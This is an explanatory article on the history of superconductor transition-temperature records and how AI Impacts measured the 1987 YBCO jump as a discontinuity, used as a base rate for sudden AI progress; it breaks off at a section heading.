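# High-temperature superconductors as AI Impacts' case study of sudden technological progress

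## Superconductors before 1986 and the expected ceiling near 30 K

High-temperature superconductors carry electric current without resistance at much higher temperatures than the metals in which physicists first saw the effect, though they must still be kept very cold. In the 75 years after 1911, the highest known superconducting temperature rose slowly from about 4 kelvin (K, degrees above absolute zero) to about 23 K. In 1986 two physicists at IBM's laboratory near Zurich found a copper-oxide ceramic that began to superconduct at about 35 K, and in 1987 a related ceramic reached 93 K.

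AI Impacts, a research project on the likely effects of human-level artificial intelligence, uses this episode as evidence about AI. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded the project in 2014, according to EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)*, and it is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last revised substantially in 2020, examines 38 trends in technologies ranging from bridges to explosives to help judge whether AI is likely to leap forward abruptly before reaching human-level ability. People who plan for AI disagree about this, and the answer affects which futures are plausible and what work is worth doing now. The frequency of sudden leaps in other technologies gives a base rate for AI, a starting estimate that evidence specific to AI can then raise or lower.

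AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts the 93 K ceramic as 140 years of progress at the earlier pace, made in one step. It is one of ten events that the researchers judged to have both clearly broken an established trend and delivered more than a century of progress at once.

### Critical temperature and the record to 1973

When a superconductor is cooled below its critical temperature, or Tc, its electrical resistance falls to exactly zero and it expels magnetic fields. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in Leiden in April 1911, in mercury, at 4.15 K.

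That is almost exactly the boiling point of liquid helium, 4.2 K, and for decades anyone using superconductors had to cool them with helium, which is expensive and hard to handle. Nitrogen, which makes up most of the air, boils at 77 K and costs far less, so a material that superconducts above 77 K has better commercial prospects. A device also has to run some way below its Tc, because the current and magnetic field that a superconductor can tolerate fall to zero as it warms to that temperature. A material with a Tc of 18 K therefore still needed helium cooling.

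The record moved in these steps:

| Year | Material | Tc |
|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Mercury | 4.15 K |
| about 1930 | Niobium | 9.26 K |
| 1941 | Niobium nitride | 16 K |
| 1954 | Niobium-tin | 18 K |
| by 1971 | Niobium-aluminium-germanium | 21 K |
| 1973 | Niobium-germanium | 23.2 K |

The record Tc rose by 19 K in the 62 years from mercury to niobium-germanium, or about 0.3 K a year. Few people were working on raising it. In *The search for high-temperature superconductors* (1971), Bernd Matthias counted only three places that had found new superconductors above 12 K: Bell Telephone Laboratories, Los Alamos and the University of California at La Jolla. He had worked at two of them and was among the most successful discoverers of new superconductors. He blamed the slow pace partly on metallurgy. The compounds with the highest Tc tended to be unstable. Some formed only under high pressure,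 and others changed into a worse crystal structure as they cooled. He thought 25 to 30 K was "a realistic possibility" and would be enough to transform power transmission, motors and magnets, but he called room-temperature superconductivity a pipedream.

Physics Today reported in April 1970 that many scientists had come to a Stanford conference partly to confirm that the fundamental discoveries in superconductivity had been made and that the field was entering a stage of detailed study. In a 1973 letter to Physics Today, Bruce W. Friday of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute guessed that most researchers would say progress was levelling off, but when he plotted the record, he found that the rate of progress had been more or less constant since 1911. He extended the line, warning that such extrapolations are dangerous, and got 77 K in the year 2140 and 300 K in 2840.

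Superconductors actually reached 77 K in 1987, about 153 years ahead of Friday's line. The line is useful because Friday drew it before anyone knew there would be a jump to measure, and it gives a figure close to the one AI Impacts reached decades later. In the short run, though, the pessimists were more accurate. After 1973 nobody beat niobium-germanium for 13 years, while the old pace would have added another 4 K.

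### Where the 30 K ceiling came from

AI Impacts writes that theory at the time "apparently predicted" an upper limit of 30 K. It cites a University of Cambridge teaching site, according to which the limit comes from BCS theory, the explanation of superconductivity that John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published in 1957.

In BCS theory the glue is the crystal lattice itself. An electron moving through a metal pulls the positively charged atoms around it slightly out of place. Atoms are heavy and slow to spring back, so for a moment the electron leaves a patch of extra positive charge behind it, and that patch attracts a second electron. The two form a loosely bound pair. At low temperature huge numbers of pairs settle into one shared state, from which the usual obstacles in a metal cannot knock them individually, and the resistance vanishes. Heat breaks the pairs up. For weak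 attraction, the theory gives

Tc ≈ 1.13 Θ exp(−1/λ), where λ = N × V.

Θ is the typical frequency of the lattice's vibrations, expressed as a temperature. In ordinary metals it is a few hundred kelvin. Physicists call a quantum of these vibrations a phonon. N is the number of electron states available for pairing, V is the strength of the attraction, and their product λ is the coupling constant.

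This formula alone does not imply a ceiling near 30 K. Deriving one also requires information or assumptions about real materials. With Θ at 300 K, a λ of 0.3 gives a Tc of 12 K and a λ of 0.4 gives 28 K, so a small error in λ makes a large error in Tc. The formula also does not give λ for a material that nobody has made.

William McMillan of Bell Labs did so in 1968. He worked out a version for stronger coupling, which Sadovskii (2021), in *Limits of Eliashberg Theory and Bounds for Superconducting Transition Temperature*, gives in stripped-down form, leaving out the repulsion between electrons, as

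Tc ≈ Θ exp(−(1 + λ)/λ).

With Θ fixed, the Tc given by this formula rises with λ. But McMillan noticed that within a family of similar metals, λ is roughly proportional to 1/Θ², so stronger coupling goes with a softer lattice and a lower Θ. Substituting this relation into the formula makes Tc proportional to exp(−(1 + λ)/λ)/√λ, which peaks at λ = 2. Each family therefore has a maximum Tc, which one can estimate from measurements on its known members.

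McMillan's estimates were 9.2 K for alloys like lead, 22 K for those like niobium, 28 K for the niobium-tin family and 40 K for the vanadium-silicon family. Zheng and Zheng (2020), in *Notes on superconducting hydrides*, point out that 30 K is not among them and that McMillan did not exclude higher values in other families. They were replying to the physicists Warren Pickett and Mikhail Eremets, who had written that McMillan's equation "was extrapolated beyond its regime of validity" to support a 30 K limit. Both remarks can be true, because other people may have done the extrapolating. The 35 K ceramic of 1986 is also below McMillan's highest estimate.

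In 1972 Marvin Cohen and Philip Anderson offered more general grounds for a limit. *Two Bounds on the Maximum Phonon-Mediated Superconducting Transition Temperature*, which Cohen later wrote with Moussa, explains why none of their arguments sets a specific temperature. One relied on the shape of McMillan's formula at strong coupling, where the formula fails. Another started from a condition on how a stable material responds to electric charge and arrived at about 10 K, but Cohen and Anderson dismissed that figure in their 1972 paper because the calculation ignored atomic-scale variations in charge within the crystal. They still warned that very strong coupling tends to lock electrons into covalent bonds and make the material an insulator, though *Dielectricity and Hard Phonons* says they never claimed this always happens. Their last argument was that the coupling responsible for superconductivity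 also softens the lattice, which may become unstable before Tc reaches its maximum. This argument has a real physical basis, but the point at which the lattice becomes unstable depends on the material.

The direct rebuttal came in 1975. Allen and Dynes, in *Transition temperature of strong-coupled superconductors reanalyzed* (1975), solved the Eliashberg equations, the fuller theory that takes over from the BCS formula when coupling is strong. For very large λ they found

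Tc ≈ 0.15 √(λ⟨ω²⟩),

where ⟨ω²⟩ is the average squared frequency of the vibrations, in matching units. Tc keeps growing with the square root of λ, and no vibration frequency caps it. They called McMillan's limit at λ = 2 "spurious", and backed this with a new measurement on an amorphous lead-bismuth alloy with λ = 2.59, which disagreed badly with McMillan's formula and fitted theirs.

The result also implies that if softening the lattice raises λ in proportion to 1/Θ², the product λ⟨ω²⟩ stays constant, so Tc levels off at strong coupling instead of peaking and then falling, as it does in McMillan's formula. This level is higher in families of materials whose electrons respond more strongly when atoms move, or whose atoms are lighter. This does not mean Tc can rise without limit, because real lattices become unstable. Moussa and Cohen combine the strong-coupling formula with the softening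 of the lattice and derive an upper bound on Tc, proportional to the frequency the lattice would have if the coupling did not soften it. For stiff materials made of light atoms, this bound can be far above 30 K.

The expected ceiling came from estimates for particular families of metals, not from a theorem, and physicists came to repeat those estimates as if they applied to everything. Sadovskii, a theorist who regards the Cohen-Anderson paper as wrong, says that other theorists criticised it at once, that its conclusion became popular anyway, and that by 1986 there was "almost total belief" that the phonon mechanism could not exceed 30 to 40 K. Anderson held to that conclusion for the rest of his life. Sadovskii is a partisan recalling the dispute, however, and there is evidence that the belief was less than "almost total". Matthias complained in 1971 that hundreds of theoretical papers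 since 1957 had promised superconductivity at elevated temperatures, at room temperature and beyond, without a single experimental success. One theory predicted that thin films would superconduct at 28 to 40 K, but no film came close. Müller, one of the two discoverers at IBM, first got the idea of a Tc near 100 K from colleagues' calculations on metallic hydrogen, as Bednorz and Müller (1987) recall in their Nobel lecture, *Perovskite-Type Oxides*.

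The 30 K ceiling was probably persuasive because it agreed with laboratory results. Theory put the maximum transition temperature for the best metal families somewhere between 20 and 40 K, and the record for metals had stood at 23 K since 1973. Reference tables by Hänisch and Wimbush in *High-Temperature Superconductors*, compiled in 2020, still define high-temperature superconductors by a "BCS temperature limit of ~30 K", although conventional phonon superconductors have since passed that mark by a wide margin. *High Pressure and Road to Room Temperature Superconductivity* (2018) calls the limit a myth.

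AI Impacts' 140-year figure is based only on the record of temperatures, so it would be the same if every theorist had expected a ceiling of 100 K. The discoveries of 1986 and 1987 did not refute a limit on phonon superconductivity, because the copper oxides most likely pair their electrons through something other than phonons, as Sadovskii himself thinks. Even a correct limit for phonons would therefore not have predicted how high the copper oxides' transition temperatures could go.

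### Oxides that superconducted before 1986

Other oxide superconductors preceded the copper-oxide ceramics. According to *Superconductivity above 10 K in Non-Cuprate Oxides* (Johnston, 2010), most researchers did not take oxides seriously as candidates for a high Tc, which until 1986 meant anything above 10 K. They had some reason for this, since niobium oxide and strontium titanate had a Tc of about 1 K at best, and the leading oxide, a compound of rubidium, tungsten and oxygen, had one of no more than 6.6 K.

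David Johnston doubled that figure by accident in 1973. As a graduate student of Matthias, he was trying to make a lithium-titanium sulphide, and the powder began to smoke when he poured it out in air. He melted it anyway and got a dark blue ball that superconducted at 11 K. The sulphide had reacted with the air, and a visiting crystallographer worked out from X-ray patterns that the superconducting part was an oxide, LiTi₂O₄. Purer samples reached 13.7 K. In 1975 Arthur Sleight and colleagues found that an oxide of barium, lead and bismuth superconducted at about 13 K. Sleight had been looking for a material that switches between metal and insulator, and the Tc surprised him.

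Both compounds are close to the boundary between metal and insulator. Johnston surveyed the known oxides and related compounds of sulphur and similar elements, and found that in about 80% of cases the metallic compound nearest that boundary had the highest Tc in its series. The copper oxides later fitted the same pattern.

Bednorz and Müller also inferred from BCS theory that the attraction V must be unusually large in these oxides, because Tc reaches 13 K even though they have few mobile electrons and therefore a small N. An oxide with the same strong attraction and more electron states might have a much higher Tc. When researchers tried to raise N in the barium-lead-bismuth compound by changing the ratio of lead to bismuth, it changed structure and became an insulator. But there were many other metallic oxides to try, and both men had spent years on the physics of oxides. They say that,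 to people with that background, the stalled record was itself a reason to give up on metal compounds.

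## The copper-oxide discoveries of 1986 and 1987, and the record since

### From nickel oxides to copper oxides

Müller and Bednorz began their search at IBM's Zurich laboratory in 1983, looking for oxides in which electrons interact unusually strongly with the lattice. In many oxides, six oxygen atoms form an octahedron around each metal ion. For certain ions, including Ni³⁺, Fe⁴⁺ and Cu²⁺, the outermost electron can occupy either of two states of equal energy, and the octahedron lowers its energy by distorting, which gives the two states different energies. Physicists call this the Jahn-Teller effect. Bednorz and Müller reasoned that an electron moving through such a crystal might drag the distortion along with it. This strong coupling could give a high Tc, as long as it did not pin the electrons in place and turn the crystal into an insulator.

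They started with lanthanum-nickel oxide, a metal whose electrons move too freely for the distortion to form. To slow the electrons, they replaced some of the nickel with aluminium, and later some of the lanthanum with yttrium, a smaller atom that strains the lattice. Both changes went too far and pushed the material towards an insulator. Replacing some of the nickel with copper kept it metallic down to 4 K, but it did not superconduct. By 1985 the two men were wondering whether their approach could work.

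Late that year Bednorz read an article by the French chemists Claude Michel, L. Er-Rakho and Bernard Raveau, who were interested in catalysts. It described an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper that conducted like a metal at and above −100 °C. The oxide contained both Cu²⁺ and Cu³⁺, and changing the ratio of barium to lanthanum would shift the balance between them. Bednorz made a series of samples within a day, but didn't measure them until after a visit by IBM's research director and a long holiday. When he cooled one in January 1986, its resistance suddenly fell by half at 11 K. Within two weeks he and Müller had raised the temperature at which the drop began to 35 K by changing the composition and heat treatment.

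The discovery also involved luck. The French compound does not superconduct, but Bednorz's wet-chemical method happened to produce a mixture containing a different, layered compound that does: La₂CuO₄ with barium in place of some of the lanthanum. According to Khurana's 1987 Physics Today report, *Superconductivity seen above the boiling point of nitrogen*, the French recipe of heating the ingredients in air at 1000 °C does not produce this compound.

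### What the 35 K figure measures

The first samples of lanthanum-barium-copper oxide (LBCO) lost their resistance over a wide range of temperatures because only one of the three compounds in them superconducted. In the best samples, resistance began to fall at 35 K but reached zero only well below 20 K. AI Impacts' figure of 35 K is therefore an onset temperature.

Bednorz and Müller submitted their paper in April 1986, and it appeared in September under the cautious title "Possible High Tc Superconductivity in the Ba-La-Cu-O System". They knew of many earlier claims that nobody had reproduced, and they did not yet have a magnetometer to test whether the samples expelled a magnetic field. They had found, however, that a larger measuring current moved the drop in resistance to lower temperatures, which fits superconductivity and makes an ordinary change from one metallic state to another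 unlikely. The magnetometer was ready in September, and it showed that the samples with a resistance drop also expelled a magnetic field.

Shoji Tanaka's group at the University of Tokyo repeated the experiments that autumn and independently identified the superconducting compound. Tanaka told Khurana that by 4 December the group had a purer specimen with zero resistance at temperatures up to 23 K. That only equals the old record for niobium-germanium, which was an onset temperature. LBCO raised the record by 12 K when measured by onset, but at first by almost nothing under the stricter test of zero resistance.

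The choice of definition matters much less for YBCO. The transition in the first samples started at 93 K and ended at about 80 K, and in a later sample of the pure compound it was complete at 92 K.

### From November 1986 to January 1987

Few people noticed the September paper. *Hole-Doped Cuprate High Temperature Superconductors*, a review by Chu, Deng and Lv (2015), attributes this to the September paper's modest title and lack of magnetic data, earlier false alarms, and the general belief that oxides are insulators. Groups in Tokyo, Houston and Beijing that were already working on oxides took the paper seriously. On 4 December 1986, at a Materials Research Society meeting in Boston, Paul Chu of the University of Houston showed data supporting the Zurich result, and Koichi Kitazawa of Tokyo then announced that his group had both electrical and magnetic evidence. Philip Anderson, in *Personal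 history of my engagement with cuprate superconductivity, 1986-2010* (2010), recalls that Kitazawa's confirmation surprised everyone.

YBCO followed LBCO by almost exactly a year, but most of the steps between them fell within about ten weeks:

| Date | Material | Highest Tc | How well it held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1986 | LBCO, Zurich | 35 K (onset) | Confirmed in November and December |
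| 25 November 1986 | Lanthanum-barium-copper mixtures, Houston | about 70 K | Sporadic and unstable |
| December 1986 | Strontium in place of barium, several groups | about 40 K | Confirmed |
| Late December 1986 | LBCO under pressure, Houston | 52 K (onset) | Only under pressure |
| 12 January 1987 | Lanthanum-barium-copper mixture, Houston | about 96 K | Gone the next day |
| 29–30 January 1987 | Yttrium-barium-copper mixture, Huntsville and Houston | 93 K (onset) | Confirmed within weeks |

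The strontium result is well supported. Tokyo, AT&T Bell Laboratories and the Institute of Physics in Beijing all reported it before the end of 1986, and the Zurich group's strontium samples reached the same onset of 40 K, according to *The route to high temperature superconductivity in transition metal oxides* (2010). Early in 1987, Bell Communications Research measured 41 K at the midpoint of the transition, where the resistance has fallen by half, and the whole transition was only about 2 K wide. Higher figures for the same compound are less well supported. In *High-temperature superconductivity* (1987), Muller and Bednorz credit Beijing with an onset of 46 K. When others spoke of more than 50 K, Bertram Batlogg of Bell Labs replied that they had to specify which point on the resistance curve they meant.

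The 52 K figure belongs to a separate series because it required a pressure of 12,000 atmospheres or more. But it gave Chu a clue about where to look next. Pressure raised Tc more than ten times as fast in LBCO as in metal compounds, and 52 K was well beyond what most theorists had thought possible.

The step to YBCO is 53 K if the record includes the strontium compound and 58 K if it goes straight from LBCO to YBCO. At the old pace of 0.3 K a year, the difference equals about 16 years of progress.

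Expectations also changed quickly. Muller and Bednorz drew a straight line through the records from 1911 to 1973 and found that one could have expected 30 K in 1990. By 14 December 1986, Chu had written to a friend in a Christmas card that he was confident of reaching 77 K. *The Search for Higher Tc in Houston* (Chu, 2017) reproduces the card. On 3 February 1987, before the yttrium result was public, Anderson told Khurana that a Tc as high as 100 K might be realistic. YBCO was a huge jump relative to the 75-year trend, but a few people closest to the work were half expecting something like it.

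### Yttrium and 93 K

Chu's next idea was to imitate pressure chemically. Replacing an atom in the crystal with a smaller one of the same valence squeezes the lattice from within. Replacing barium with strontium, which is smaller, had raised Tc, but calcium, which is smaller still, lowered it. The other option was to replace lanthanum with yttrium or lutetium.

Chu had meanwhile brought in a former student, Maw-Kuen Wu, who was at the University of Alabama in Huntsville. On 29 January 1987 Wu called Chu to say that a sample mixed in the proportions Y₁.₂Ba₀.₈CuO₄ had shown a resistance drop above 77 K. The next day he took it to Houston, where the group reproduced the drop and found that the sample also expelled a magnetic field. They sent two papers to *Physical Review Letters* on 5 February. The US National Science Foundation announced the result on 16 February without giving the composition,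 and the papers appeared on 2 March.

The reasoning had led to a suitable element, but it was partly wrong, because yttrium had not simply squeezed the old crystal. The superconductor in the greenish mixture was a black compound, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, with a different structure from LBCO. When the Houston group replaced some of the yttrium with gadolinium, a strongly magnetic element that normally destroys superconductivity, Tc did not fall. Yttrium seems to act mainly as a spacer that holds the structure together, and nearly every rare-earth element can take its place, including lanthanum. Chu and colleagues later concluded that the signal that vanished in January had come from the lanthanum version of this structure. If so, they had briefly made a 90 K superconductor from the original Zurich ingredients.

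Their account of the unstable signals is a participant's history, published long afterwards in a field where priority and patents mattered. Khurana's 1987 report independently supports the public dates and shows how close other laboratories were. Bell Communications Research had made yttrium-barium-copper samples on 3 January, more than three weeks before Wu's call, but early magnetic measurements on a related yttrium oxide had looked unpromising. After the Chinese newspaper *People's Daily* named the three elements on 25 February, the Bell researchers measured their samples' resistance and found a transition at 91 K.

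Other groups could easily join the research because the materials are made by mixing powders, baking them, pressing them into pellets and baking them again. Only one of the 3,080 abstracts contributed to the American Physical Society's March 1987 meeting was about LBCO. But at the meeting itself, on 16–20 March, more than a thousand physicists queued for a hastily arranged evening session on the new oxides, and groups there reported Tc above 90 K in a series of related compounds.

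### The ambient-pressure record after YBCO

At the end of 1987, a physicist at an industrial laboratory told the *Wall Street Journal* that researchers had already put more hours into copper oxides than into all earlier superconductors. He argued that any copper oxide with a Tc above the 90s should have turned up by then, and that people should look elsewhere. On 22 January 1988 a Japanese newspaper reported that Hiroshi Maeda and colleagues had found superconductivity at up to 105 K in an oxide of bismuth, strontium, calcium and copper. Chu's group reproduced the result in three days. In February Zhengzhi Sheng and Allen Hermann at the University of Arkansas replaced the bismuth with thallium and passed 120 K, and the thallium compounds eventually reached 125 K.

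All these materials contain flat sheets of copper and oxygen, which carry most of the current. Other layers between the sheets supply or remove electrons. Stacking more of these sheets close together raises Tc up to a point. In the bismuth family, Tc is about 22 K with one sheet, 80 K with two and 110 K with three, and it falls with more than three. A mercury compound with three sheets, HgBa₂Ca₂Cu₃O₈, reached about 133 K in 1993. *Chemistry and High Temperature Superconductivity* (Attfield 2010) gives 138 K as the highest value in the mercury family.

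The record rose by 40 K in the six years after YBCO was discovered. It then did not change for more than three decades, much longer than the 13-year pause before 1986.

In March 2026 a Houston team that again included Chu raised the record to 151 K, using the same mercury compound (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026, *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*). The team squeezed crystals about a tenth of a millimetre across between diamonds, which raised their Tc above 150 K, then cooled them to 4.2 K and suddenly released the pressure. The crystals kept much of the gain, with onset temperatures of 147 to 151 K at ordinary pressure, compared with 133 K before treatment. X-rays showed no new crystal structure, so the researchers attribute the effect to strain or defects that the sudden release locks in.

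The new state is fragile. One sample held at 77 K kept a Tc close to 149 K for three days, but warming another to room temperature lowered its Tc from 147 to 143 K. A crystal removed from the diamond cell for magnetic tests superconducted through most of its volume at about 140 K, only slightly above the best earlier mercury samples. Another gave a signal at 172 K that disappeared on the next cooling, and Deng and colleagues could not reproduce it. The 151 K result is an advance in Tc, but it came from treating tiny crystals of a known compound, whereas YBCO was a new compound that labs could easily make in a furnace.

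### Records under high pressure

Under pressure, the record has gone much higher in two different groups of materials. The mercury compound reached 164 K in 1994 at 31 gigapascals (GPa), or about 300,000 atmospheres. *Evidence for superconductivity at 190 K in a pressure-overdoped cuprate* (Mark, Do and colleagues, August 2026) reports that the Tc of a three-sheet bismuth compound rose from 109 K at ordinary pressure to 190 K at 60 GPa, the highest yet reported for a copper oxide. The team detected the superconductivity by magnetic methods. The result depends on squeezing the sample evenly. In a stiffer mixture of the compound and salt, Tc did not rise at pressures above 30 GPa.

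The highest transition temperatures come from compounds rich in hydrogen. Hydrogen sulphide reached 203 K in 2015. Lanthanum hydride followed at about 250 K, at roughly 180 GPa, though Deng and colleagues put its best value at 260 K. In October 2025, *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reported superconductivity in LaSc₂H₂₄, a hydride of lanthanum and scandium, with an onset of 298 K (25 °C) at 260 GPa, about 2.6 million atmospheres. Resistance fell to zero in two of the team's cells, and a magnetic field of 9 tesla lowered the transition by about 11 K, as expected for a superconductor. The samples were only 10 to 20 micrometres across, too small to test whether they expelled the field.

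The hydrides are conventional phonon superconductors. Hydrogen is the lightest element, so its vibrations are very fast, and in these crystals they couple strongly to the electrons. Because the hydrides are conventional, their Tc can be calculated. Song and colleagues predicted their compound's structure and a Tc of 296 K at 250 GPa before they made it. Nobody had a comparable calculation for the copper oxides in 1986.

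Magnesium diboride passed 30 K by the same mechanism and without applied pressure. It was an ordinary laboratory chemical, but its Tc of 39 K was discovered only in 2001. Chemists had surveyed similar compounds of boron with the transition metals, but magnesium diboride seemed uninteresting because magnesium lacks the d-electrons they thought mattered. Replacing its boron with a lighter isotope raises Tc by about 1 K, a sign that vibrations of the boron atoms pair the electrons. In YBCO, a heavier isotope of oxygen shifts Tc by only 0.3 to 0.5 K, whereas the simple BCS formula gives a shift of about 5 K if oxygen vibrations alone set Tc.

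### Liquid nitrogen and usable wire

The immediate practical change was that liquid nitrogen could replace liquid helium as the coolant. A teacher could now show a magnet floating above a superconductor with little equipment. On 6 March 1987 Batlogg predicted, "We will be living in a different world ten years from now."

Wire was the obstacle to most large uses, which need a material that carries a heavy current in a strong magnetic field. A high Tc does not guarantee that. The niobium compounds already in use could carry up to 5,000 amperes per square millimetre, according to Muller and Bednorz. The first good measurement on YBCO at 77 K, with no external field, gave 11. In a copper oxide, the two electrons of a pair stay within a few atomic spacings of each other, so a thin flaw where two ceramic grains meet is enough to severely restrict the current.

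Bismuth compounds offered a way around this problem, because their layers slide over one another like those of graphite, so rolling the material into a wire lines up the grains. They became the first generation of high-temperature wire, although they carry less current in a magnetic field than YBCO does. The jump in Tc had taken about a year, but long lengths of bismuth wire took roughly a decade to arrive, and tape coated with YBCO took about two. Useful products took decades, and in 2015 Chu and colleagues were still describing devices as prototypes. In *Epilogue*, a collection of researchers' views by Chu, Canfield and colleagues (2015), Guy Deutscher of Tel Aviv University wrote that better wire might one day allow magnets of about 10 tesla to run at liquid-nitrogen temperature.

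### The odds of another family above 100 K

Attfield tried to estimate how rare a discovery like the copper oxides is. By 2010 researchers had found seven families of superconductors that matched or beat 23 K at ordinary pressure, and only the copper oxides went above 100 K. Attfield assumed that about 1,000 families were known in all, and fitted the best Tc of each of the top families, plus niobium-germanium, to a Fréchet distribution, a curve that statisticians use for rare extremes such as floods. The fit gives the chance that a new family's best Tc exceeds a temperature T as

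P = 1 − exp(−(5/T)^1.5), with T in kelvin.

The chance is about 1% at 100 K and about 0.2% at 300 K. But a 1% chance implies about ten families above 100 K among 1,000, and there was only one. Attfield therefore widened the estimate to between 0.1% and 1%, so chemists might have to find several hundred new families to get another above 100 K.

The estimate is rough because it rests on eight data points and a guessed total. One of the eight is the copper oxides themselves, so a forecaster could not have calculated this probability in 1985. The estimate also treats each new family as a random draw, but Attfield expected chemists to do better by searching among materials that resemble the known successes, such as layered compounds with a high proportion of non-metals.

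## How AI Impacts measured the jump, 2015 to 2020

### Three published sizes

AI Impacts has published three different estimates of the size of the superconductor jump. In January 2015, Grace (2015) wrote that the record had made "something like 150 years of progress in one jump in 1986", and ranked the case as the most interesting after nuclear weapons. She treated the arrival of the copper oxides as a single event and gave no calculation. Hsu reported in the *Discover* magazine article *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* that the project then knew of only two jumps of more than 100 years, nuclear weapons and the superconductors.

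By June 2017 the figure was smaller. Davey (2017) quotes Grace in *Using History to Chart the Future of AI* as calling the jump "close to 100 years of progress in one go". The article links this to a rise from about 30 K in the 1980s to 130 K within seven years of 1986, which does not fit the 100-year figure well. If the earlier trend is taken as the average yearly rise from 1911 to 1986, gaining 100 K in seven years put the record about 280 years ahead of it. If the record had instead been growing by a constant percentage, the lead would be about 48 years.

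Several people had worked on the project's cases since 2015, with varying methods, and in 2019 AI Impacts tried to make the methods consistent. In February 2020 it published a separate page on superconductors, which splits the event in two and lists four jumps of about ten years or more:

| Year | Material | Tc | Earlier rate | Jump | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Niobium nitride | 16 K | 0.27 K a year | 14 years | No |
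| 1986 | LBCO | 35 K | 0.30 K a year | 26 years | No |
| 1987 | YBCO | 93 K | 0.41 K a year | 140 years | Yes |
| 1987 | Bismuth-strontium-calcium-copper oxide | 105 K | 1.17 K a year | 10 years | No |

The AI Impacts page has small errors in its dates. The background paragraph gives 1986 for the discovery of YBCO, though the table has the correct year. The table gives 1987 for the bismuth compound, but the announcement came in January 1988.

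### The formula, worked for YBCO

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the size of a jump as the number of years by which a new record is ahead of the old trend. For a straight-line trend, the calculation is:

earlier rate = (last record − first record) ÷ years between them

jump = (new record − last record) ÷ earlier rate − years since the last record

AI Impacts compared YBCO with the earlier trend, which ran from mercury at 4.15 K to LBCO at 35 K. The record rose 30.85 K in the 75.18 years between AI Impacts' dates for the two, or 0.41 K a year. YBCO added 58 K, which would have taken about 141 years at that rate. It took one year, so YBCO came about 140 years ahead of the trend.

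Subtracting the elapsed time matters more for LBCO. Its gain of 11.8 K equals 39 years of progress at the rate from 1911 to 1973, but nearly 13 years had passed without a new record, so the jump is only 26 years. AI Impacts designed the measure this way so that sudden progress does not count if it only makes up for a slow period.

The earlier rate depends only on the first and last records in the trend, and LBCO is the last. LBCO raised the rate from 0.30 to 0.41 K a year, which made the next jump look smaller. At the rate from before 1986, YBCO alone would be 189 years ahead of the trend. A line of best fit through all the records from mercury to LBCO rises by 0.36 K a year, which gives 161 years. Starting the trend later makes the jump smaller, but still more than 100 years. It is 125 years if the trend begins with niobium in 1930 and 108 years if it begins with niobium-tin in 1954.

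AI Impacts treats an old trend as ended, and recognises a faster one, only from the third point onwards, so that one surprising record does not immediately change what counts as normal. The bismuth compound was the third copper oxide in the data, and its ten-year figure comes from a line that still starts in 1911, on which its gain of 12 K equals 10.3 years of progress. The compound's correct date is a full year after YBCO's, which reduces the figure to just over nine years, below AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity.

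The thallium compounds came next, superconducting at up to 125 K. Against the trend starting in 1911, they would count as another jump of about 15 years. The table omits them, apparently because AI Impacts had by then switched to a second trend starting in 1986, on which a gain of 20 K was not unusual.

### Why only YBCO counts as robust

A jump can appear large because the trend before it was unclear. If the earlier points are few or scattered, many lines fit them about equally well, so a new point that misses one of those lines is not very surprising. AI Impacts therefore had a researcher judge whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend. There is no numerical test for this. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the judgements as her own and says that a more ambiguous trend requires a bigger jump.

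Only mercury, lead and niobium had held the record before niobium nitride, and three points are barely a trend. The bismuth compound came directly after a much bigger jump, when the normal pace of progress was unclear. Grace rejected LBCO because "the trend wasn't all that even beforehand", and thought its discovery was surprising mainly for theoretical reasons.

Her view of LBCO fits the numbers. The record rose almost 7 K in one step in 1941, then only 7 K more over the next 32 years. If the straight line from mercury to niobium-germanium had continued, the record would have been 27 K in 1986. LBCO was 8 K above that line, and niobium nitride had been almost 3 K above it. YBCO was 58 K above the previous record, about three times the whole gain from 1911 to 1973, and far above any straight line through the earlier points.

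### Straight line or constant percentage

The choice of curve changes the result far more than the choice of starting point. AI Impacts treated the record as rising by a fixed number of kelvin each year. The usual alternative is exponential growth, in which the record rises by a fixed percentage each year. The formula is then:

growth rate g = ln(last record ÷ first record) ÷ years between them

jump = ln(new record ÷ last record) ÷ g − years since the last record

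The record rose from 4.15 K to 35 K in 75.18 years, so g is 0.0284, or about 2.9% a year, and the record doubles roughly every 24 years. YBCO multiplied the record by 2.66, which would take 34.5 years at that pace. Subtracting the year that passed leaves a jump of about 33 years instead of 140. LBCO's jump shrinks from 26 years to about 2.

AI Impacts' calculations for YBCO include a weighted average of the exponential and straight-line results, with weights of 35% and 65%. The ordinary average is 103 years, and the geometric average, which multiplies the results instead of adding them, is 85 years. Only the ordinary average passes the 100-year threshold for a large discontinuity, and raising the exponential weight to 38% would bring it below that threshold too. The published table uses the straight-line result alone.

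Before 1986, a straight line fit the records better than an exponential curve. The line from mercury to niobium-germanium passes within 3 K of every record between them, while an exponential curve with the same endpoints is more than 6 K too low in 1941. The choice is less clear once LBCO is included. A straight line from mercury to LBCO is almost 7 K too high in 1973, while the exponential curve is only about 1 K too high there but still 6 K too low in 1941. AI Impacts responded by raising the weight it gave the exponential trend from 20% for LBCO to 35% for YBCO.

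AI Impacts' written rules are to treat a trend as linear if it does not curve upwards, and to lean towards exponential when the case is ambiguous. At the end of 1986, a forecaster had six slowly rising points and one, LBCO, that bent the curve upwards. Under these rules, the forecaster had a good argument for an exponential trend unless they dismissed LBCO as a fluke, in which case they would have kept the straight line.

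Later records do not settle the matter. The 2012 blog post *superconductors picture of progress* says the full timeline looks as if an exponential would fit it, but calls such a fit "highly misleading". It is misleading, because an exponential through mercury and YBCO would put the record above 450 K by 2026. The slower exponential from before YBCO has done better. It reaches 109 K in 2026, and the actual record at ordinary pressure, 151 K, is about 11 years ahead of it. That record is more than 240 years ahead of the straight line from before YBCO. Someone who in 1986 expected percentage growth would therefore say that the long pause after 1993 has erased most of YBCO's lead.

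### Which records to count

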